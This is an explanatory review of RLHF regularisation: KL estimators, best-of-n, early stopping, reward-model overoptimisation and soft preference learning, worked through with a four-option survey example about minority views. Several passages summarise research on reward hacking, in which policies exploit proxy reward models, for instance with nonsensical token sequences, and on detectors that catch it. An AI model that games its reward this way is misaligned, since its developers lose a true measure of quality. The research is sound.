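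Two common estimators of the KL divergence are K1, which is −ln ρ, and K3, which is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The earlier policy answers "yes" 90% of the time, while the reference does so 50% of the time. When the policy answers "yes", K1 is 0.59 and K3 is 0.14. When it answers "no", K1 is −1.61 and K3 is 2.39. Weighted by how often the policy gives each answer, both average 0.37 nats, which is the true divergence. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples.

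Training follows the gradient of the KL estimate, which can be wrong on average even when the estimate itself is right on average. The outcome also depends on whether the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward as a plain number or puts it in the loss, where the software differentiates it directly. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the gradient for all four combinations of estimator and placement, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with each.

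| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Put in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient; stable training | Gradient averages zero; unstable training |
| K3 | Biased gradient; partial or complete collapse | Gradient of the opposite KL, token by token; stable training |

Putting K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average, whatever the value of β. GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, normally puts K3 in the loss. The penalty then behaves like forward KL, which runs from the reference to the policy and prevents the policy from erasing a view outright. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also reports this behaviour, though it found K3 unstable in its own setting. A third estimator, based on the squared log ratio, has the correct gradient when the policy trains on its own fresh samples. According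 to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the training library verl offers an option that combines K3's value with this third estimator's gradient.

At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored a relative 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain when trained with K1 in the reward rather than K3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, with rewards from an answer checker, so their results don't show which choice preserves more variety. The results do imply that two developers who report the same β may be optimising different objectives, and that the closed-form target describes only some of those objectives.

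### Who still uses a KL penalty

Lambert says that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty towards a reference policy as of 2026, while many other forms of regularisation appear in one generation of models and are gone by the next.

Practice is more divided when a program checks the answers. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows recipes from 2025 and drops the KL penalty (β = 0), whereas *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty as a common addition. The main reason for a penalty is weaker in this setting because an answer checker is harder to fool than a learned reward, but no such checker exists for a policy trained on people's opinions.

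### Best-of-n: restraint without training

A developer can also optimise against the reward without changing the model's weights, by drawing n responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. The number n sets the optimisation pressure, and n = 1 is equivalent to sampling from the reference policy.

The KL divergence of this procedure has a simple formula if every response has a different reward and a very small probability. Rank all possible responses by reward and let u be the fraction of the reference's output that scores below a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1), so the log ratio between the two distributions is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Under the best-of-n density, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

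KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. The divergence grows only logarithmically with n, so best-of-n looks like mild optimisation.

Many papers have used the formula as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, and that the true value can be far lower when a few answers have most of the probability. In their example, the reference model gives two answers equally often, and one has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the other answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for n = 10. The formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, but the true KL is 0.69, already close to ln 2, which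 it never exceeds.

### The price of removing a view

The same limit applies to any view. Suppose a view makes up a share q of the reference policy's outputs, and a new policy never expresses it but otherwise keeps the reference's proportions. Every remaining response becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely. The log ratio is therefore the same for everything the new policy produces, and its average is

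KL = −ln(1 − q).

This is the smallest possible divergence, because any other policy that omits the view also changes the relative probabilities of the remaining answers, which adds to the divergence. Removing a 1% view requires 0.01 nats, and removing a 10% view requires 0.105. If the reference in the four-option example already matches the survey, removing B, C and D requires 0.60 nats and leaves only the answer that 55% of people chose.

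Erasing a minority view can add little reverse KL because reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so a response the policy never gives contributes nothing. Forward KL would be infinite in that case, and it is much larger than reverse KL even when the erasure is incomplete. For best-of-16, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives upper bounds of ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats, for reverse KL and 15 − ln 16, or 12.2 nats, for forward KL.

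The table applies several methods to the survey-matching reference. The best-of-n rows assume that every answer expressing A outscores every answer expressing B, and so on down to D. They use the exact formula from Beirami and colleagues, in which the probability of returning a given answer is the probability that all n draws score no higher than that answer, minus the probability that all n score lower.

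| Policy | A | B | C | D | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0 |
| D removed, the rest in proportion | 61% | 22% | 17% | 0% | 0.105 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 81% | 11% | 6% | 3% | 0.15 |
| Best-of-2 | 80% | 14% | 5% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Best-of-4 | 96% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.46 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |

Drawing two responses and keeping the better one cuts D from 10% to 1%. With four draws, A rises from 55% to about 96%, and D appears only when all four draws are D, which happens once in 10,000 times.

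Real reward models' scores also depend on wording and length, so a well-written D will sometimes beat a clumsy A, and the actual losses should be smaller than these. If the scores depended only on style, the KL from best-of-4 could still reach 0.64 nats, all of it from choosing better-written answers, but the shares would stay at 55, 20, 15 and 10. So a total KL of half a nat can leave minority views intact or remove nearly all of them.

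### What a budget guarantees to a minority

The KL divergence between two policies' distributions over views cannot exceed the divergence between their distributions over full texts, so under a cap of d nats on a prompt, any view with a share above 1 − e^(−d) in the reference cannot disappear from the answers to that prompt. That threshold is 9.5% for a cap of 0.1 nats, 39% for 0.5 and 63% for 1. With the target of 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used, the threshold is 99.97%, and the policy could confine itself to any set of texts that the reference produces about once in 3,000 samples.

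A KL cap lets a rare view lose a much larger fraction of its original share than a common one. Under a cap of 0.1 nats, a view that makes up half of the reference model's answers cannot fall below 28%, which is more than half of its original share. A view that makes up 10% can fall to 0.09%, less than a hundredth of its original share.

Developers usually monitor the average KL over prompts, which gives even less protection. If one prompt in twenty concerns a contested question like the one about inequality, giving answer A every time on those prompts adds only 0.03 nats to the average. The change is also hard to see in per-token figures, since 0.60 nats over a 300-token response is 0.002 nats per token.

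These are worst cases that a KL cap permits. The optimal policy under the cap is less extreme, because it reweights the reference smoothly and keeps some probability on every view until the budget is large enough to erase the minority view, here 0.60 nats. But the reward determines which views lose probability, and in this problem it favours the majority. A small KL divergence is better evidence that a model has kept its skills than that it has kept minority views. Lambert reports a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of earlier abilities closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model (R² = 0.96). In that study the loss was a side effect of learning something else, whereas a reward fitted to majority preferences directly lowers the probability of minority answers. To find out whether those answers survive, a developer has to sample answers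 to contested questions and count the views.

### Large reward gains at little KL

A small budget can also fail to contain errors in the reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy reward into the true value of a response and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They proved that, in this case, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value has light tails, such policies are no better than the reference in the limit.

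The proof works by moving a tiny amount of probability to responses with enormous rewards. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference. A policy that gives responses with rewards above 10,000 0.1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. Raising the threshold to a million and lowering the frequency to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Nearly all of the policy's responses are unchanged, so their average quality is too. As with the erased view, the KL divergence stays small because it weights each change by how often the policy gives the response.

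The result shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. It also assumes heavy-tailed rewards, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed consistent with light tails, though not every test was clear. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a chat model, but its scores on random token sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

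They also proved that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. In experiments, though, gold reward eventually falls as optimisation continues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence is the assumption that fails, because the features that inflate a reward model's score may also make a response worse.

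Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and modelled optimisation as keeping only outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more, the goal keeps improving even if the two are correlated. But they also constructed a case where the error is heavy-tailed and largest when the goal is lowest. In that case, selection drives the goal to its minimum. Guarantees for KL-penalised learning with an imperfect reward still tend to assume light tails, and *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

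For best-of-n, *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of each prompt's reward distribution and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy. But its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so "heavy" here means that many responses score near the maximum, which differs from the condition in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

Zhang, Li and colleagues replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures in which KL is the case of order 1. Higher orders penalise large increases in a response's probability more severely. They prove that capping a divergence of order above 1 limits how far the proxy reward can rise, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. To test this, they made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10, and used a stronger reward model to stand in for the gold reward. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed under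 a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off with Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10. The same contrast appeared when a policy learned to exploit a reward model by producing nonsensical token sequences, so heavy tails can arise from the attack itself.

Removing a minority view requires no more divergence under this stronger restraint than under KL. A policy that drops the view raises every other response's probability by the same factor, so the Rényi divergence is −ln(1 − q) at every order. Zhang, Li and colleagues show that, for orders above 1, the optimal policy gives no probability to responses whose reward is below a threshold that depends on the budget. With the survey-matching reference, an order-2 cap of 0.29 nats is enough for the optimal policy to drop D completely, whereas a KL cap of the same size would leave D a small share.

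## Early stopping

A developer can also limit optimisation by stopping training while the reward is still rising. Fewer training steps mean less optimisation pressure. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and can choose among them afterwards. One run therefore produces models optimised to different degrees, whereas each value of β needs its own run.

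### Training steps as a penalty coefficient

In an idealised form of training, stopping early and penalising KL divergence produce the same policy. Suppose that each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η × reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Theorists call this the exponentiated-gradient or mirror-descent update, and it coincides with the natural policy gradient when the policy has a separate adjustable score for every response. The multipliers accumulate, so after t steps

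π_t(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(ηt × r(y)) / Z_t,

where Z_t does the rescaling. The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form with 1/β in place of ηt. Stopping after t steps is therefore equivalent to training to completion with

β = 1/(ηt).

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, describe this path as a sequence of small penalised optimisation problems. Each step maximises expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current policy, and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next step.

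With a step size of 0.1 and a uniform reference, the four-option policy reaches β = 2 at step 5 and β = 1 at step 10, where its answers match the survey's 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent. By step 15 the shares are about 69, 15, 10 and 5 percent, so stopping five steps late cuts D's share almost in half. By step 20 they are 81, 11, 6 and 3 percent, and by step 100 practically every answer is A.

The formula also gives how fast the policy moves away from the reference. Early in training, the KL divergence is about half of (ηt)² times the variance of the reward over the reference's responses. Its square root therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps t, as does the reward.

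A developer can combine a penalty with stopping. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives the mirror-descent update with a penalty towards a fixed reference. If each response has a fixed reward, repeating that update for t steps gives an effective coefficient of

β / (1 − (1 − βη)^t).

At β = 0.5 and η = 0.1, this is 1.25 after 10 steps, 0.78 after 20 and 0.50 after 100. The penalty sets the minimum, and the stopping point determines how far above it the run ends, so a developer who stops too late loses less diversity than they would without a penalty.

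### Why real training leaves this path

Ordinary gradient training doesn't multiply probabilities by exp(η × reward). Give each response y a score θ(y), with its probability proportional to exp(θ(y)). The idealised step adds η × r(y) to every score. A step along the ordinary gradient of expected reward adds

step size × π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

The extra factor π(y) makes common responses change faster than rare ones. Suppose the policy gives two equally good answers 60% and 10% of the time. The idealised update keeps their ratio at six to one. Under the ordinary gradient, the first answer's logit rises six times as fast as long as both earn above-average reward, so the ratio widens. The same factor also slows the removal of rare, low-reward answers, so the ordinary gradient doesn't always reduce variety relative to the idealised update, but it does favour the answers that were most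 common under the reference model.

Huang and colleagues prove that the damage can be severe. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. They then apply REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, using exact gradients to remove sampling noise. Expected reward rises throughout the first phase, yet the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this if it is weak enough to let the policy reach a high reward. On the idealised path, by contrast, the best response never becomes less likely. One constructed problem doesn't show how often this happens in language models, though Huang and colleagues expect it to persist there. If it does, a checkpoint from the middle of a run might almost never give even the answer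 that most people prefer.

Real networks also share parameters between prompts. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured how similar a model's internal features are for unrelated prompts and responses. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing the same way. When features align like this, one part of the update raises the probability of a rewarded token in other contexts too, even where the token doesn't fit. Training on one prompt then makes the model more confident on others. The idealised path doesn't have this effect because it treats every prompt separately.

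Experiments with reference resets, in which a developer periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one, also suggest that the optimisation route matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds at coefficient β have the same ideal optimum as a single round at β/k. In its experiments, the two approaches reached similar proxy rewards, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward.

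Huang and colleagues also recommend resets, and prove that they prevent the loss of the responses with the highest reward, but the proof doesn't cover other responses. Because the reference moves along with the policy, after enough resets the policy gives only the majority's answer, however strong the penalty is in each round.

### Where gold reward peaks

The main evidence on when to stop comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would have required a very large number of labels, so they replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million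 to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score as the KL divergence grew.

The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. One question in the best-of-n data was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 draws, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, the top answer was a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the gold score was back up to 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

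Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The fitted gold reward, relative to the starting policy's score, is d(a − bd) for best-of-n and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b ln d − b, so the peak is at ln d = a/b − 1.

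| Method | Gold reward | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − bd) | a²/(4b²) | a²/(4b) | 4 times the peak KL |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b ln d) | exp(2(a/b − 1)) | b × exp(a/b − 1) | 7.4 times the peak KL |

These peaks are broad. According to the fitted curves, a reinforcement learning run that stops at half the peak's KL has 95% of the maximum gain, and one that continues to twice the peak's KL has 92%. For best-of-n, the figures are 91% and 83%. Stopping slightly before or after the peak therefore loses little gold reward, so a developer can stop earlier for other reasons.

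Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They trust the reinforcement learning curve less near its start, where its slope is infinite. A run stopped early to protect diversity may well end in that region.

Larger proxies reduced b, which moves the peak to a higher KL. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely moved the peak. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same point, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL.

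### Does a penalty do more than stopping?

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, then varied the penalty in a separate experiment. The gold score at a given KL distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL, so they compare its effect to early stopping.

At a given KL, a penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between the two. This could not happen on the idealised path, where a penalised policy and a stopped one with the same KL would be the same policy. A likely explanation is that the penalised objective favours the highest proxy reward available at each KL, whereas part of the KL in an unpenalised run comes from changes that don't affect the reward.

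They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, so even their runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained. They compared scores rather than distributions of answers, so the equivalence may not extend to how well minority views are preserved.

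The later paper *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama2-7B models stopped this way had higher win rates on two sets of prompts than models trained with a KL penalty on the same kind of reward model. The paper's explanation is that the penalty confines the policy to a region too small to contain the best available improvements.

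### More comparisons extend the useful budget slowly

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data improved the gold score, but they found no clean law for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one. The achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget in nats.

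The argument assumes that the gold rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference can then gain at most σ√(2K). The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which only some fraction p suit any given prompt, and the policy has no information about other responses. It can therefore do no better than choose the top response among about 2pM candidates, and the largest of N normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 ln N). Once K is larger than about ln(pM), the data set the tighter limit, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

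To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them, and varied the number of pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to tell which was better. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M). The √(log M) curve fit slightly less well when they randomly reversed a third of the labels, and it still fit well when they replaced best-of-n with direct reweighting by exp(reward/β).

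The experiment measured how the peak gain grows with data, but the advice to let K grow like log M comes from the theory. Nobody in the study trained a policy or collected human labels. Taken literally, the advice means that doubling the comparisons adds only 0.7 nats to the useful budget. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, roughly doubles the budget if p is close to 1.

These budgets are large enough to allow a loss of diversity. The natural logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6, and ln(pM) would still be 5.7 if only one response in a thousand suited a given prompt. Removing the minority answers B, C and D from a policy that matches the survey takes 0.60 nats. Even at 5.7 nats, a budget that makes full use of the preference data is about ten times that. Most of the budget may go to changes in style and quality instead, but it doesn't have to.

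Collecting fresh comparisons partway through has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k stages, each with a new reward model, would add b × d × ln k to the gold reward, if a and b stay the same and the distances d add up across stages. By their formula, the gold reward then peaks at k² times the original KL. Better data therefore justifies longer training, which gives minority answers more time to disappear.

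### Diversity starts falling before gold reward peaks

A developer might want to stop training when gold reward peaks, or when the policy has lost as much variety as the developer will accept. These two points need not coincide, because even a policy that maximised the gold reward would give everyone the same answer to a given prompt.

The four-option example shows how far apart the two points can be. Suppose the proxy reward is identical to the gold reward. Starting from a uniform reference, the policy matches the survey at step 10, with 43% of the possible gain in reward. At step 20 it has 77% of the gain, and D is down to 3%. Gold reward never peaks, so a developer who waits for it to fall will train until only A is left.

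Tomihari's experiments come close to this situation. He fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, then trained it with GRPO, treating an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth, so there was no gap between proxy and gold for the policy to exploit. The entropy of the response's first token fell at every epoch (one pass through the training prompts). The average distance between sampled responses, in both meaning and style, also fell throughout training. Tomihari then split the training data into high-reward and low-reward groups and trained for one epoch on each. First-token entropy ended at 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group, with wide variation between prompts, which suggests that most of the sharpening comes from reinforcing responses that score well. The first token is a crude guide to the views in a response, but the distances between whole responses show the same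 trend.

The loss of diversity also spreads between prompts. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on maths problems with an answer checker. They counted the distinct final answers each run produced during training and compared this with the same number of samples from the untrained model. The trained models produced fewer distinct answers even on problems they had never solved, where every attempt earned zero and the reward therefore gave no signal to change the answers. Concentrating on the right answer to solved problems had narrowed the answers to unsolved ones. The trained models solved new problems faster at first, but ended up solving fewer in total than sampling from the untrained model did.

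Most of the variety lost on unsolved problems consisted of wrong answers, and no human preferences were involved, so this is only indirect evidence about contested questions. It does suggest that training on thousands of other prompts, where one answer gets a clearly higher reward, could narrow the model's answers to a question on which people are evenly split, even if the reward gap on that question is small. Early stopping can't target only the affected questions, because it ends training on every prompt at once.

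### What to watch during training

The proxy reward can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising after quality has begun to fall, and training loss is no better a guide. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as KL increased, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With weak KL constraints, the best checkpoint came about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy at ranking preference pairs predicted which checkpoints were good.

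Held-out evaluation scores reveal the peak, although they are noisy and take computing time. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose ending a run after two consecutive falls in the evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. They tested the rule in a simulator where 60% of RLHF runs overoptimised and the rest stayed healthy. It caught 99% of the bad runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping runs at a fixed point, either halfway or 65% of the way through, also ended 64.5% of the healthy ones, and waiting for the training loss to level off missed more than 60% of the bad ones. They modelled the simulated scores on the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found, so the test shows that the rule detects that pattern, but real runs may be less regular.

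Tracking KL divergence takes almost no extra compute. Because the gold peak falls at a similar KL for policies of different sizes, a developer could locate it once, with careful evaluation, and stop later runs with the same method and reward model at that value. But as with a KL budget, a developer can't tell much from a small total KL about which answers the model has stopped giving.

Entropy takes equally little compute to track and measures diversity more directly. In Tomihari's runs it fell from the start, with no peak or bend to show when to stop, so a developer has to choose a minimum in advance. Entropy can also mislead if the reference model favours an unpopular answer, because it then rises at first as the popular answers catch up.

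Counting the views in sampled answers to contested questions remains the most direct check, but it takes many samples at every checkpoint. With 30 answers per question, there is a 4% chance of missing a view that the policy gives 10% of the time. With 100 answers, the estimate of a 10% share has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a fall to 1% but not to 7%. Reliably detecting a 1% view takes about 300 answers. A developer could then keep the last checkpoint at which held-out quality has not begun to fall and the minority views are still above the chosen minimum.

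### If the target is biased

Xiao and colleagues regard early stopping as the straightforward response to the bias they describe in RLHF, and note that OpenAI appears to have used it. They argue that it can reduce the bias but not remove it, because the target of training is still biased. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that keeping the policy close to its starting point limits the damage from errors in the proxy reward but does not correct them.

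Early stopping answers the part of the objection that concerns small β, because a stopped run never reaches its target. A run that would eventually produce A 99.99% of the time does no harm if it stops at 55%. On the idealised path, every intermediate policy is the optimum for some larger β and has all the variety which that β allows.

Early stopping doesn't solve the problem with the reference, whose odds between answers carry over in full at every step of the idealised path. With the earlier reference, which gives A 70% of the time, training starts 0.06 nats from the survey and moves towards a β = 1 target that is 0.28 nats from it. A run that stops halfway, at ηt = 0.5, gives A 82% of the time and is 0.16 nats from the survey. Stopping there avoids some of the harm, but the checkpoint that best matches the population is the one before training. If the reference underrates the popular answers,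 the path approaches the survey before moving past it, but the step at which it is closest differs between prompts.

Xiao and colleagues propose an alternative objective whose optimum matches the reward model's preferences regardless of the reference model. Training still starts from the reference, though, so the objective helps only if training runs long enough to approach that optimum. With idealised steps of size 0.1 and an entropy bonus of weight 1 in place of the KL penalty, the reference's log odds would keep 35% of their original weight after 10 steps and 4% after 30.

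## Separating the entropy bonus from closeness to the starting model

A KL penalty, a KL budget and early stopping all carry the reference policy's odds between answers into the trained policy. A developer can weaken that influence by splitting the KL penalty into an entropy bonus that rewards variety and a term that rewards closeness to the reference, then weighting them separately. In theory, the policy can then come close to the population's proportions from almost any reference. But the closeness term also keeps the text readable, so its weight can't be too low.

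### Two terms under one coefficient

The KL penalty puts a single coefficient on both an entropy bonus and a pull towards the reference. The pull comes from the cross-entropy, the average of −ln π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses, which is low when the policy writes text that is likely under the reference:

KL divergence = cross-entropy − entropy.

Slocum and colleagues separate the two weights in a method they call soft preference learning:

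maximise: expected reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy to the reference.

Setting α = β gives the ordinary KL penalty. In general, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α).

If the reward fits people's choices, exp(r(y)/α) is proportional to p(y)^(1/α), where p(y) is the share of people who choose y. So α alone determines how far the policy exaggerates the majority's lead, and the ratio β/α determines how much the reference model still influences the policy. At α = 1 the exponent on p(y) is 1, which Slocum and colleagues describe as proportional representation. The policy matches these shares exactly only if the reference is uniform or β is zero, but a small β comes close. For example, at β = 0.1 and α = 1, reference odds of 7 to 1 shrink to about 1.2 to 1.

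The table shows the optimum for the four-option survey with β = 0.1 and the reference that gives A 70% of the time and each of the other answers 10%.

| α | A | B | C | D | A's share under a KL penalty with β = α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 98% |
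| 1 | 60% | 18% | 13% | 9% | 90% |

Splitting the penalty makes a large difference only when α is also large. At α = 0.2, A dominates the rest under either method.

Slocum and colleagues also derive a loss that trains directly on preference pairs, as DPO does. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it is

−ln σ( α ln[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − β ln[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). DPO has β in both places. Suppose that 73% of people prefer one of two responses, a reward gap of 1, and the reference gives both equally often. DPO at β = 0.1 then has to make the preferred response e^10 times as likely as the other, or about 22,000 times. With α = 1, the loss is lowest when it is only 2.7 times as likely.

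### Temperature on tokens and on whole responses

The optimum of soft preference learning is the DPO optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled, which is equivalent to sampling from the DPO optimum at a temperature of α/β. A temperature T raises probabilities to the power 1/T, so temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and those below 1 sharpen it. Slocum and colleagues call α/β a global temperature because it acts on the probabilities of complete responses, whereas developers normally apply temperature to each next token.

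Token-level and global temperature generally give different distributions, as *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves. They differ because token-level temperature rescales the probabilities at every step, by a factor that depends on the text so far, whereas global temperature rescales them once, over all responses.

Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 40% of the time and then always writes the same sentence. The other 60% of the time, it starts with "No" and then uses one of two wordings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Its most likely response is the first "No" wording, at 42%. With a token-level temperature of 2, the "Yes" response rises to 45% and the first "No" wording falls to 33%, which reverses their order. With a global temperature of 2, their probabilities are 37% and 38%, so the order stays the same. Slocum and colleagues consider this an important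 advantage because the response that most people prefer remains the most likely one.

In the same example, global temperature also has an unwanted effect. It raises the total for "No" from 60% to 63%, because "No" has two wordings and both gain, whereas flattening should bring the two answers closer together. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example of the reverse case, with a temperature of one half. Answers that begin with a token whose continuations are uncertain get 21% of the probability under global temperature and 31% under token-level temperature. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) likewise finds that sharpening whole responses favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations. Flattening whole responses has the opposite effect, favouring tokens that lead to many unlikely continuations.

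This matters for proportional match because the entropy term applies to texts rather than views. Suppose a view has N equally likely wordings with the same reward. Its share of the optimum is proportional to N^(1 − β/α) times the terms for its reward and its reference share. Under a KL penalty the exponent on N is zero, so the number of wordings has no effect. At β/α = 0.1, a view with twice as many wordings gets 1.9 times the share. The table above avoids the problem by treating each option as a single response. In free text, α = 1 matches the population's preferences between texts, but the proportions of views can still be wrong.

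### Experiments with soft preference learning

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on the HH-RLHF preference data for 5,000 steps, with β = 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11, which is slightly past α = 1. They compared these models with an ordinary DPO model sampled at token-level temperatures from 1 to 1.5. Above 1.5, the DPO model's output was nearly always incoherent.

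The evaluation drew 16 responses to each of 500 held-out prompts and measured their diversity by embedding distance, logical disagreement and differences in content. It measured quality by the score from a separately trained reward model, by cross-entropy to the reference, and by win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of mostly technical queries, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Pairing each diversity measure with each quality measure gives nine trade-off curves. On all nine, soft preference learning had a better trade-off than DPO at raised temperatures. On six, it also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens. On the other three, at least one of these rules was competitive, and the rules need no retraining.

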